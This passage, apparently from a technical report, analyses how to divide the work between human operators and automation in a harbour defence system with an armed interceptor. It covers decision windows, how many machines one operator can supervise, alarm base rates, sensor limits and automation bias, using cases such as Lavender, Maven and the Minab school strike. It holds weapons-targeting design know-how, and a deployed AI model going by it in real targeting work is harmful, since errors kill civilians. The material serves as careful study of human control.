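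| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown, with the operator doing the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, results tended to be better while it worked and worse after it failed, but the pattern was far from uniform. Situation awareness declined in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. Workload fell in six of 12 and rose in two.

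Both performance correlations were stronger in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep up with the situation and can take over more easily. They also rejected the rule of thumb that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk. They advised that operators keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

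The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Because the correlation is between rankings, it could be close to −1 even if the losses were small. Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments, and none of the experiments let participants practise with a failure beforehand, so a trained harbour operator who has rehearsed failures might cope better. On the other hand, the breakdowns in these experiments were complete, whereas harbour software could keep running and recommend the wrong boat with high confidence. The finding is good enough to make human choice the starting point for the launch decision, but it doesn't show how much slower or less accurate the operator would be after a failure.

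Researchers have disputed how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with fellow human factors researcher David Kaber that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to real operating environments, where outcomes probably depend on more than how people process information. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, offered a limited defence, replying that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The dispute matters for the harbour, where weather, orders and radio traffic affect the operator's performance as much as the division of functions might.

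A 2014 review of driving research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness under both kinds of automation than when they drove manually. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. So the harbour designer cannot assume that automatic classification will reduce the operator's workload, or that an operator with spare time will spend it watching boats.

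### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The meta-analysis treats levels as a useful ranking, but the Defense Science Board had concluded two years earlier that the Pentagon should abandon them. Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them counter-productive for design because they focused on the computer at the expense of its collaboration with the operator. The studies also implied that machines come in discrete grades of intelligence, and that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, although its functions may be at different levels at the same time.

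Bradshaw and colleagues agreed with this verdict and added two objections. Levels make it easy for designers to treat very different kinds of work, such as doing a task and coordinating with a teammate, as equivalent. They also give little help with the hard step of turning an analysis of people's work into a software design.

The complaint about assigning one level to a whole mission applies more to careless use of the ladder than to the four-stage model, because Parasuraman and colleagues, like the NASA engineers, gave different functions different levels. The meta-analysis also addressed the charge that levels have no consistent order. It held that two systems could not be ranked if one had a higher level at an early stage and the other had a higher level at a late stage, and none of its 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

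The Board's objection to using levels as a development plan still holds despite these replies. Moving the harbour's launch function from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder means that the system no longer needs the operator's consent to launch, although the operator can still veto it. A programme manager who treats this move as the next milestone is mistaking a choice about control for a technical improvement. Levels can help specify a single function, but they should not be used to plan the system's development.

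The Board proposed replacing levels with a framework that has three views of the same design. One view covers users at different ranks. The operator of a vehicle or sensor controls its movement and monitors its condition, a team leader plans and replans the mission, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and deals with contingencies. For every function at each rank, the designer decides whether to assign it to the person, the computer or both. The harbour operator does the vehicle operator's job and much of the team leader's, which a single level for the interceptor would not show.

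The next view covers the mission over time, because the best division of work may change with the surroundings and the response time required. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a later Pentagon briefing, Schuette summarised this view as "dynamic redistribution of responsibility". The Board noticed that developers had concentrated on the expected middle of a mission, such as following a planned route. A harbour designer with the same habit would specify the interceptor's run to the target but not who loads the permitted area at the start of the watch or who brings back an interceptor that found nothing to attack.

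The remaining view concerns five trade-offs across the whole system. One is between optimal performance and resilience. A system that gives more precise results in familiar situations may be more brittle in unfamiliar ones. For example, harbour software tuned to the boats that call every week could handle them very well but fail when a new type of ferry arrives. Another trade-off is between efficiency and thoroughness, where the danger is getting locked into a wrong plan. Software that assigns the interceptor to the first suspicious boat saves computation, but may be slow to revise the assignment when a more dangerous boat appears behind it. The other trade-offs are between central and distributed control, local and global views, and short-term and long-term goals.

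The Board's framework covers much more of the system than a scale of levels does. Unlike NASA's questionnaire, though, it does not produce a recommended level for a function. A designer who works through its three views ends with a list of consequences and still has to decide which to accept.

### Checking what each party needs from the others

Even when a table lists a performer and a supervisor for every function, the assignment can fail because a performer lacks something that another party should have supplied. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed interdependence analysis to find such gaps. For each function, the designer asks what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how it must be able to direct the other's work.

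An operator working with the classification software must be able to observe the evidence for a label, such as the camera image and the radar track, as well as the label itself. The operator must also be able to predict which boats the software tends to confuse and when it is likely to lose track of one. To direct the software, the operator must be able to correct a label and have the correction take effect everywhere, including in the list of boats that the interceptor may approach. The software must also receive a signal that the operator has seen an alert. Without that signal, it cannot distinguish an operator who has considered a boat and dismissed it from one who is looking at a different screen.

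The method can also be used to identify machines that perform a function well but don't report what they are doing, a problem Bradshaw and colleagues warn about. Assigning functions by ability would miss this problem. For example, an interceptor might steer perfectly but never report which boat it is chasing.

The harbour has four parties: the operator, the commander, the classification software and the interceptor's controller. They form six pairs, and asking three questions about each pair in both directions produces 36 answers for each function. A small team could manage that for the decision to launch but probably wouldn't for recording the weather, so it makes sense to begin with the functions where a mistake could kill someone.

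### A function table for the harbour

The assignments below combine these methods. Automation is heavy in acquisition, analysis and implementation, and the operator keeps the choice of action.

| Function | Performer | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the permitted area and hours | Commander | Commander's superior | There is time to consult before the watch begins |
| Detecting and tracking boats | Software | Operator | No person can watch every bearing all night |
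| Classifying each boat | Software | Operator | Software can sort many boats quickly, and the operator can correct a label |
| Alerting the operator | Software | Operator | Ranking saves time, provided that every boat stays on the display |
| Warning a boat by radio, light or loudspeaker | Operator | Commander | A reply is evidence that somebody is aboard |
| Judging whether it is an uncrewed attack boat | Operator | Commander | The operator may know of a regatta or a distress call that the software does not register |
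| Choosing to engage | Operator | Commander | An error could kill people, and making the choice keeps the operator familiar with the situation |
| Launching and steering the interceptor | Interceptor's controller, after consent | Operator | Steering needs faster corrections than a person can give |
| Breaking off the interception | Operator, or the controller if the interceptor leaves the permitted area | Commander | Stopping should not depend on one party |
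| Recovering an unused interceptor | Interceptor's controller | Operator | The task is routine, but other boats may be in the way |

One weakness in the dependencies is that the commander supervises four functions during the watch but is not at the console. Unless the operator has time to call, the commander can supervise them only through orders given beforehand and a review afterwards, and so cannot correct a mistaken judgement while the interceptor is on its way.

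The operator checks the software's label using the same cameras as the software. Salt on a lens could mislead both, so their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it appears. The response to a radio warning provides separate evidence, but silence proves little because a fishing crew may have its radio switched off.

There is also no row for noticing that conditions have gone beyond what the software can handle. Frizell (2024), writing about warships, points out that a system outside its design conditions may not work as intended and will need outside intervention, and that the extent to which people can then intervene is not a simple matter. The harbour designer should add this function and assign it to both the software and the operator. The software can measure visibility, count the boats and raise an alarm at fixed limits, while the operator watches for conditions that nobody thought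 to measure.

With that row added, the operator performs or supervises ten of the eleven functions. On a quiet night, these functions come up one at a time. When two boats approach together, the operator has to warn both, judge both and choose whether to engage either, while still checking the labels on everything else in the harbour.

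## Checking the time and attention the operator will have

The harbour operator can warn and judge two boats, and choose which to engage, only if there is enough time before they arrive. A function table has no column for time, so the designer has to check it separately. Whether there is enough time depends on how fast events move, how many objects need attention at once, how many decisions each object needs, and how often the operator is interrupted. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, name operational tempo and the volume of information as possible limits on people who supervise several processes at once.

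### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for an operator to judge and act after the machine has presented the information and before action is too late. For an approaching object:

decision window = (distance at which tracking starts − distance by which the object must be stopped) ÷ closing speed − machine processing time

As an illustration, suppose an attack boat approaches the pier at 20 metres per second, or about 39 knots. The radar starts tracking it at 5 km, and the interceptor has to stop it by 1 km. The boat covers the 4 km between those points in 200 seconds. The software needs 20 seconds to classify the boat and display it, which leaves the operator 180 seconds. If the operator takes 30 seconds to judge each boat, there is time to judge six.

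The operator has to make those judgements one after another. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) points out that people can switch quickly between complex problems but can solve only one at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue. If six boats arrive abreast, the last is only 1.6 km from the pier when the operator turns to it. Ten boats would take the operator 300 seconds, and the last would reach the pier 40 seconds before the operator began to look at it. The operator can then no longer give or refuse consent for every boat, although the software and the interceptor are the same as on a quiet night.

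A fast object can leave the operator no time to make a judgement. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, an object covers the same 4 km in about 13 seconds and would reach the pier 3 seconds before the software had finished processing it. To give the operator 30 seconds for a single judgement, the radar would have to start tracking the object at 16 km.

Extra decisions and interruptions reduce the number of boats further:

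boats the operator can judge = (decision window − interruptions) ÷ (decisions per boat × time per decision)

The harbour example allows one 30-second decision per boat. If the operator also spends 15 seconds warning each boat and listening for a reply, each boat takes 45 seconds and there is time for only four. A one-minute radio call from the commander would also reduce the number to four, even if the operator needed no time afterwards to recall where things stood. The interceptor's run to the target uses some of the available time too, and a 30-second run would leave time for one fewer boat.

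When boats arrive one by one, the interval between them matters more than the window. One boat every 30 seconds would keep the operator constantly busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the harbour operator could keep up with one boat every 43 seconds.

### How many machines one person can supervise

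The harbour has one interceptor, so it would need more to act on several approvals. Each additional craft would need some of the operator's attention. Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as one way to measure how much attention a robot demands.

The calculation uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to an acceptable state.

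fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an interceptor can patrol for 120 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it patrols, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out is seven.

This assumes that a machine keeps working while the operator deals with it. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* contrasts a car, which moves while the driver steers it, with a factory robot, which stands still during setup. If each interceptor also stopped while the operator dealt with it, only six of the seven would be working at any moment.

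Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a machine spends waiting for attention, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 20 seconds reduces the fan-out from seven to four. Cummings and Mitchell present even the lower figure as an upper limit, not a prediction.

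The formula also treats the machines as identical and independent, and it works best when the times they need attention are spread evenly. In an attack, several interceptors would probably need attention at once. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) argue that neglect and interaction times are useful only if supervisors can schedule their attention predictably, which is often impractical in combat.

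Neglect time is hard to measure too. Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. This method consistently overestimated how long users would leave a robot alone. Videotapes showed that users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve low-level problems. Similarly, an operator who doesn't trust an interceptor near yachts may leave it alone for only one minute, even if it can run unattended for two.

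Interaction time is not fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If interaction time rose from 20 to 30 seconds in a larger fleet, the harbour's fan-out would fall from seven to five, before counting any waiting time.

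The designer should calculate fan-out and the decision window together, because both draw on the same operator's attention. Three interceptors that each need 20 seconds of attention in every 140 would take up 43% of the operator's time. That leaves about 103 seconds of the 180-second decision window, enough to judge three boats instead of six.

### Experiments with aircraft and missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. An easy half-hour session contained seven events that required a change of plan, and a hard one contained 13. Three participants worked from a table of times, three saw the schedule as a graphic timeline, and another three had the timeline and recommendations for avoiding busy periods. For the remaining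 three, the software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Participants' failure to notice that an aircraft needed attention accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easy session and 72% in the hard one. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula for the hard session, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of support. Participants who received recommendations struggled because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

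The veto group's predicted fan-out still fell by 36%. Automatic firing saved these participants some work, but they had to notice when a plan had gone wrong. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier studies of people who controlled several vehicles. Those studies reached very different totals for how many vehicles one person could control.

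| Vehicles | Number per operator | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Up to 12 | Managed the mission while the missiles flew and navigated themselves |
| Search munitions | Up to 8 | Set high-level goals while the munitions detected targets and divided the work |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | About 5 | Supervised the mission with software support |
| Combat aircraft that proposed their own plans | 4, after tests with 4, 6 and 8 | Accepted, rejected or replaced the plans |
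| Small surveillance aircraft | 2, if the automation was reliable | Handled both navigation and sensors |

The operators with the most vehicles had the least to do for each one. However, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn against direct comparisons, because the studies defined control differently and used different levels of automation. The figure for search munitions was also based on assumed abilities that no operational munition had at the time.

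The review contains conflicting evidence on consent and veto. In experiments with up to four aircraft, consent gave better performance, awareness and trust than veto. In other experiments, veto helped operators to schedule and carry out tasks, while performance under consent could fall sharply as workload rose. This may be because consent keeps operators familiar with events but requires them to act on every decision, which becomes too much work as decisions increase. If so, consent would be better for the harbour on an ordinary night but not in a mass attack.

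Ordinary practice has been more cautious than the experiments. *GURU* (2026) notes that US civil rules still bar one person from controlling more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also cites a 2019 statement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that each military aircraft needed at least one operator. DARPA's CODE programme tried having one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation.

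### One commander and a swarm

Another DARPA programme, OFFSET, tested much larger groups. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where two commanders mostly took turns directing small drones and ground robots around a US Army urban training site.

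The commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave robots orders such as surveying a building. Software could pick suitable robots for each order, and the robots, some real and some simulated, planned their own routes and tried to resolve blockages. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload on a scale up to 100 from measurements including heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classed a score of 60 or more as overload.

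Over 12 shifts, about 3% of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range. But on the day important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many as possible of 91 real vehicles moving, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

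That is longer than the harbour operator's 180-second window. A low average workload would therefore be poor evidence that the operator could cope with ten boats, because the overload is likely to happen when the boats arrive.

The commanders' comments help to explain the peaks. Both found it burdensome to select individual vehicles when they could not rely on the software to do it. Questions from colleagues also took effort, because the commanders had to leave the virtual scene mentally and then return to it. At one point, position reports were at least half a minute late, which one commander described as "flying blind". An attack boat moving at 20 metres per second would travel 600 metres in half a minute.

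Both operators had worked on the system's development since 2017, so they were unusually well prepared. The workload estimates also have weaknesses. Adams and colleagues couldn't use eye tracking with the headset, so they estimated visual workload with a model. They also had to fill gaps in the noise and speech data. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

Recognition was easier in the exercise than it would be in a harbour, because printed tags stood in for hostile people, civilians and explosive devices. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. They measured workload, not the accuracy of judgements about individual targets. Their result supports the claim that an expert can direct about a hundred robots through group orders, but not that anyone could approve a hundred separate attacks.

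The single commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on orders, so a designer who counts only the person at the main console will underestimate the crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account from OFFSET, describes five roles: a commander who followed the situation without directly commanding the swarm, an operator who turned the mission plan into orders, an engineer who monitored the network and the robots' condition, field officers, and support staff.

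More recently, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes in the number of drones affect operators. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones and had to report the colour of the one drone that disappeared in each clip. A change of two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell after increases of eight or more and rose after decreases of that size. After small reductions, participants tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same.

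Hunt and colleagues suggest easing operators in with small increases where possible, but an attacker would have good reason to send ten boats at once. The study is only a rough guide to that situation, because its participants watched for missing drones and did not have to direct them or decide whether to attack.

Display design also affects workload. *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, notes that as fleets grow, operators have to switch between individual drones and the wider mission. Many existing interfaces spread the information operators need across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps, which makes it harder to understand the situation as a whole.

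### Fitting the work to the time

The designer could fit ten boats into the 180-second window by cutting each judgement to 18 seconds, but the operator would then have less time to notice that a boat has a crew. Reducing the number of decisions is safer. Software could, for example, set aside ferries on their scheduled routes. If it set aside four boats, the other six would just fit, though all ten should stay on the operator's display.

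Barnes and colleagues describe a more elaborate version of this remedy, in which a supervising program monitors the other machines and suggests changes when something unexpected happens. In their laboratory's experiments on convoys, short explanations of the program's reasoning helped operators avoid misusing it, while unnecessary information made performance worse. A harbour version might recommend which interceptor to send and give one reason. The operator would still have to judge the boat, but would no longer have to compare the interceptors.

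Grouped approval saves time by letting one decision cover several boats. If the operator could judge two groups of five in 60 seconds each, ten boats would take 120 seconds. However, one of the five boats in a group may be a fishing boat. Grouping is reasonable for sending a warning, because a mistaken warning does little harm. For an attack, the operator would need evidence about every boat in the group, and collecting it could use up most of the time saved.

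A second operator would preserve individual judgement. Each operator would need 150 seconds to handle five boats, leaving 30 seconds for coordination. In one OFFSET shift, the two commanders divided the site and worked at the same time. One reported a lower workload, but the other reported a higher one, partly because of the extra talking and the need to work out who had caused events near the boundary. Two harbour operators would need a clear boundary on the water and a rule for boats that cross it.

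Narrowing the mission can help without adding staff. Closing the channel at night, as suggested for the turret, would leave fewer boats to judge. Better sensors would also give the operator more time. If tracking began at 8 km instead of 5, the operator would have 330 seconds, enough for 11 boats, provided the pictures were clear enough at that distance.

Changing from consent to veto does not give the operator more time to judge. With ten boats and enough interceptors, the operator could still examine only six, and the interceptors would attack the other four without anyone judging them first. The time allowed for a veto also tends to be short. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, Patriot operators in the Iraq war had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, half the time the harbour operator needs for one boat.

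An operator veto is easier to justify for the object moving at 300 metres per second, because no fishing boat moves that fast. Barnes and colleagues describe a defence against incoming missiles that the operator can override until a critical time limit, after which it acts automatically. But *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), written for a NATO research group, recommends high levels of automation only for rigid tasks with a low probability of system failure, and advises against them in changing situations such as command and control. A busy harbour where the operator has to judge small boats is also a changing situation.

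The harbour designer could therefore require consent for up to four boats at a time, which takes 120 seconds and leaves a minute for interruptions. The requirement should specify what happens when a fifth boat appears. The commander might arrange for a second operator to take over part of the harbour. If nobody is available, the commander might have people leave the pier while the interceptors hold back from any boat the operator has not judged.

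## Checking what the sensors let the machine and the operator know

The harbour operator has the full 180 seconds to decide only if there is something to judge as soon as the software displays a boat. At that point the boat is still 4.6 km away, and the operator may see only a dot with a speed beside it.

The controller uses sensor measurements to track a boat or steer the interceptor, and sensors also supply most of what a remote operator knows. A gunner on the pier can look up from the sight and listen for voices, but an operator in a control room has only the screen and the radio. Sensors that are good enough for the controller may not be good enough for the operator. The commander allows attacks only on boats with nobody aboard, but radar can guide the interceptor to a boat without showing whether anyone is aboard.

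### From a measurement to the fact that matters

Radar measures the distance, bearing and speed of whatever reflects its signal. It can't show whether a crew has surrendered or is civilian. The operator has to infer this from signs that other sensors may pick up, and each sign can mislead.

| What the operator needs to know | Nearest available sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the boat attacking the pier? | Course and speed on radar | A rescue boat may take the same course at the same speed |
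| Is anyone aboard? | A figure on camera, or a reply to a warning | The crew may be in the cabin with the radio off |
| Has the crew surrendered? | Raised hands, a white flag or a stopped engine | The camera may not show a gesture at night or at long range |

According to Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, close-in guns such as the Phalanx also destroy friendly objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within the set limits. These measurements don't show whether an object is friendly. Measuring speed more precisely would not help, because a friendly aircraft can fly as fast as a hostile one.

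If a sensor can register the relevant fact, range and resolution determine how early it does so. Suppose a harbour camera has 1,920 pixels across a 10° field of view. At 5 km the picture spans 875 metres, so a 7-metre boat covers about 15 pixels and a person about one. At 2 km a person is nearly three pixels wide. If the operator cannot make out a person any farther away than that, the useful decision window starts when the boat is 2 km away. It lasts 50 seconds, because the interceptor must stop the boat by 1 km. The operator then has time for one 30-second judgement instead of the six that would fit if the window started at 5 km.

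A 1° field of view would make a person about 11 pixels wide at 5 km and restore the full window. But covering a 70° sector would take 70 such views, so the radar would have to point the camera at one boat at a time. The designer should therefore calculate the decision window from the moment the sensors can show the fact the decision depends on, which may be long after the radar first detects the boat.

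Delay makes the picture out of date. If video arrives two seconds late, a boat moving at 20 metres per second is already 40 metres from where it appears, and in a crowded channel another boat may have taken its place. Software can correct for a known delay by projecting the boat's course forward, but it can't correct for a turn the boat made in those two seconds.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, limits what the operator sees from the interceptor's own camera. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 25 frames per second needs about 1.24 billion bits per second. A radio link that carries 5 million can send it only after compression by a factor of about 250, which removes detail. The controller on board can still use the full picture, so it and the operator are working from different evidence. (What the interceptor does if the link fails altogether is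 a matter for the design of its controls.)

The positions and labels of ten boats, by contrast, take only a few thousand bits per second. A low-bandwidth link therefore encourages designers to send the operator the software's conclusions without the images they are based on.

### How often an alarm is right

How far the operator can rely on an alarm also depends on the base rate, the proportion of contacts that are hostile. Suppose the harbour software flags 95% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Even with this accuracy, most alarms will be false if fewer than about 2% of contacts are hostile.

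share of alarms that are right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

The table applies this to an open harbour and to waters closed to civilian traffic. The numbers of boats are averages over many similar periods, so some are fractions.

| | Open harbour | Closed waters |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Hostile boats among them | 10 | 40 |
| True alarms | 9.5 | 38 |
| False alarms | 19.8 | 0.2 |
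| Share of alarms that are right | 32% | 99.5% |
| Hostile boats missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged contacts that are hostile | 0.05% | 17% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the open harbour, about two alarms in three are false, so an interceptor that attacked every flagged boat would attack more harmless boats than hostile ones. That is a strong reason to require consent. In closed waters, only about one alarm in 190 is false, so accuracy alone gives little reason to require a check, though the law or the commander may still require one.

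The operator has a different job in closed waters. About one in six contacts that the software has *not* flagged there is hostile (bottom row of the table), so the operator's time is better spent looking for missed boats than confirming alarms. A console that displays only flagged boats would prevent that search.

A human check doesn't remove all the errors in the open harbour either. Suppose the operator confirms 95% of the true alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. The operator would then approve the alarms for about nine hostile boats and two harmless ones. Even that result assumes the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, although both use the same cameras.

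### Narrowing the place and the targets

Closing the waters makes alarms more reliable because it removes harmless boats that the software might flag. Boulanin and Verbruggen found similar limits on loitering weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. People decide in advance where the weapon will search, for how long, and for what category of target.

A limit on targets can help when the harbour has to stay open. Suppose the software ignores boats slower than 20 knots, and this excludes 900 of the 990 harmless boats and none of the hostile ones. If it still wrongly flags 2% of the remaining 90, it produces 1.8 false alarms, and 84% of its alarms are right. The 2% is probably too low, because these 90 are the harmless boats that most resemble attackers. If the software wrongly flags 10% of them, only about half its alarms are right. The designer would have to measure the error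 rate on fast boats instead of reusing the figure for all traffic.

The closed-waters result also depends on the estimated number of attackers. If only one of the 50 contacts is hostile, about half the alarms are false. Civilian boats may enter closed waters because they are in distress or never heard of the closure, which makes mistakes about them especially serious.

Schraagen warns that a weapon sent into a general area may harm bystanders if people live there, and that a broad class of targets increases the risk of false positives. Small areas can be dangerous too, as two uses of drones in 2026 suggest. In January a Swedish drone flew over a snow-covered test range, ranked the objects it found and dropped an explosive on an armoured engineering vehicle. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people had drawn the map and set the parameters,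 and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly towards a petrol station. Software on board then selected a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and exploded nearby. Specifying a location did little to protect anyone because a petrol station, unlike a closed test range, attracts civilians.

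### What the software settles before the operator looks

Software in an unarmed system can still determine who gets attacked. In the harbour, the software filters out contacts it classifies as waves, then ranks and labels the rest. If ten boats arrive and the operator has time to examine only six, the ranking determines which four the operator never examines.

*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) separates descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of such software. In the harbour, these would be showing a boat's track, projecting its course and recommending which boat to intercept. Recommendations influence the choice most directly, but Bode points out that the systems' data and outputs generally lack the context needed to understand people's behaviour. A track heading straight for the pier looks more threatening to someone who doesn't know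 that a regatta finishes there. Bode concludes that adding a person at the end of the process may give only the appearance of control.

Labels and scores can have this effect when the person has little time. Lavender, an Israeli system, scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025) quotes an officer who used it and told the *Guardian* that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military replied that the database could not be the sole basis for an attack and that officers also followed manual procedures.

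Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) puts the list of targets at 37,000. At 20 seconds each, one person could go through the list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The officer's account shows that a procedure can include human approval and still leave almost no time to question a score, though it does not establish how other officers worked.

Official formatting can also hide where a claim came from. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, relays a CNN account of an American analyst who asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely identified nuclear weapons components, and the analyst used AI again to format the finding as an ordinary intelligence report. Commanders had aircraft in the air and boarding teams getting ready before officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

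Commanders can also lack information that someone in their own organisation has recorded. On 28 February 2026, an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had noted years earlier that the site was in use as a school, but in a tool not linked to the main target database.

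Accounts differ on how far AI contributed to the Minab strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, a later Bloomberg investigation blamed flawed intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI, with some personnel relying too heavily on the Maven Smart System, American software that combines intelligence and helps to select targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In both accounts, the people who approved the strike lacked the information about the school that should have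 stopped it.

The volume of machine-processed intelligence is also growing. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quotes an official who expected Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. An opponent may exploit dependence on such intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that systems which mix military data with commercial and public sources are more exposed to forged documents and synthetic images.

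The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because the difference is often a person who is prone to automation bias. That goes too far, since people found the error in the cargo ship case. They had time to examine the report and could trace how the analyst had produced it. A harbour operator with 30 seconds and a coloured label has neither the time nor the information to do the same.

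### Pictures, scores and explanations

The designer can show the harbour operator the camera picture, the software's confidence in its label, or its reasons for choosing that label. Each gives the operator a different way to catch an error.

A picture lets the operator notice something the software isn't designed to detect, such as a fishing net over the side. But it takes longer to examine than a label, uses more bandwidth and doesn't help if a person is only one pixel wide. It also needs a date and time, because an old satellite image of Minab could have misled viewers even if it was sharp.

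A confidence score is easy to misunderstand. An operator who sees "95%" beside a boat may think the boat has a 95% chance of being hostile. But if 95% is the share of hostile boats that the software detects, the chance that this boat is hostile is 32% in the open harbour. A more useful display would show how often recent alarms of the same kind, in similar traffic and weather, were correct.

An operator who reads an explanation such as "fast, direct course, no reply" can see which signs the software used, and that none of them shows whether anyone is aboard. The convoy experiments that Barnes and colleagues describe offer some support for short explanations, but the operators in those experiments were assessing suggested changes to a plan, not deciding whether a boat had a crew.

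That evidence doesn't show which display is best for judging a boat. A designer could find out by giving trained operators the same recorded approaches with each display, then counting the mistakes they catch and timing them. Until then, it is reasonable to start by showing a recent picture with a one-line reason, and leaving out any score the designer cannot tie to local results.

### Recognition in snow, rain and camouflage

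The base-rate calculation kept the software's error rates fixed, but they change when conditions differ from its training data. Public evidence about systems in service is limited, and the final report of the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified. Recent research on similar software gives some idea of how error rates change.

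Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones in mean average precision, which combines how well a detector finds, labels and draws boxes around objects. Foliage and netting lowered the score most.

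The vehicles in these pictures were mostly close and still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A supervising operator who sees a box drawn neatly around a real vehicle may assume that the label is right too.

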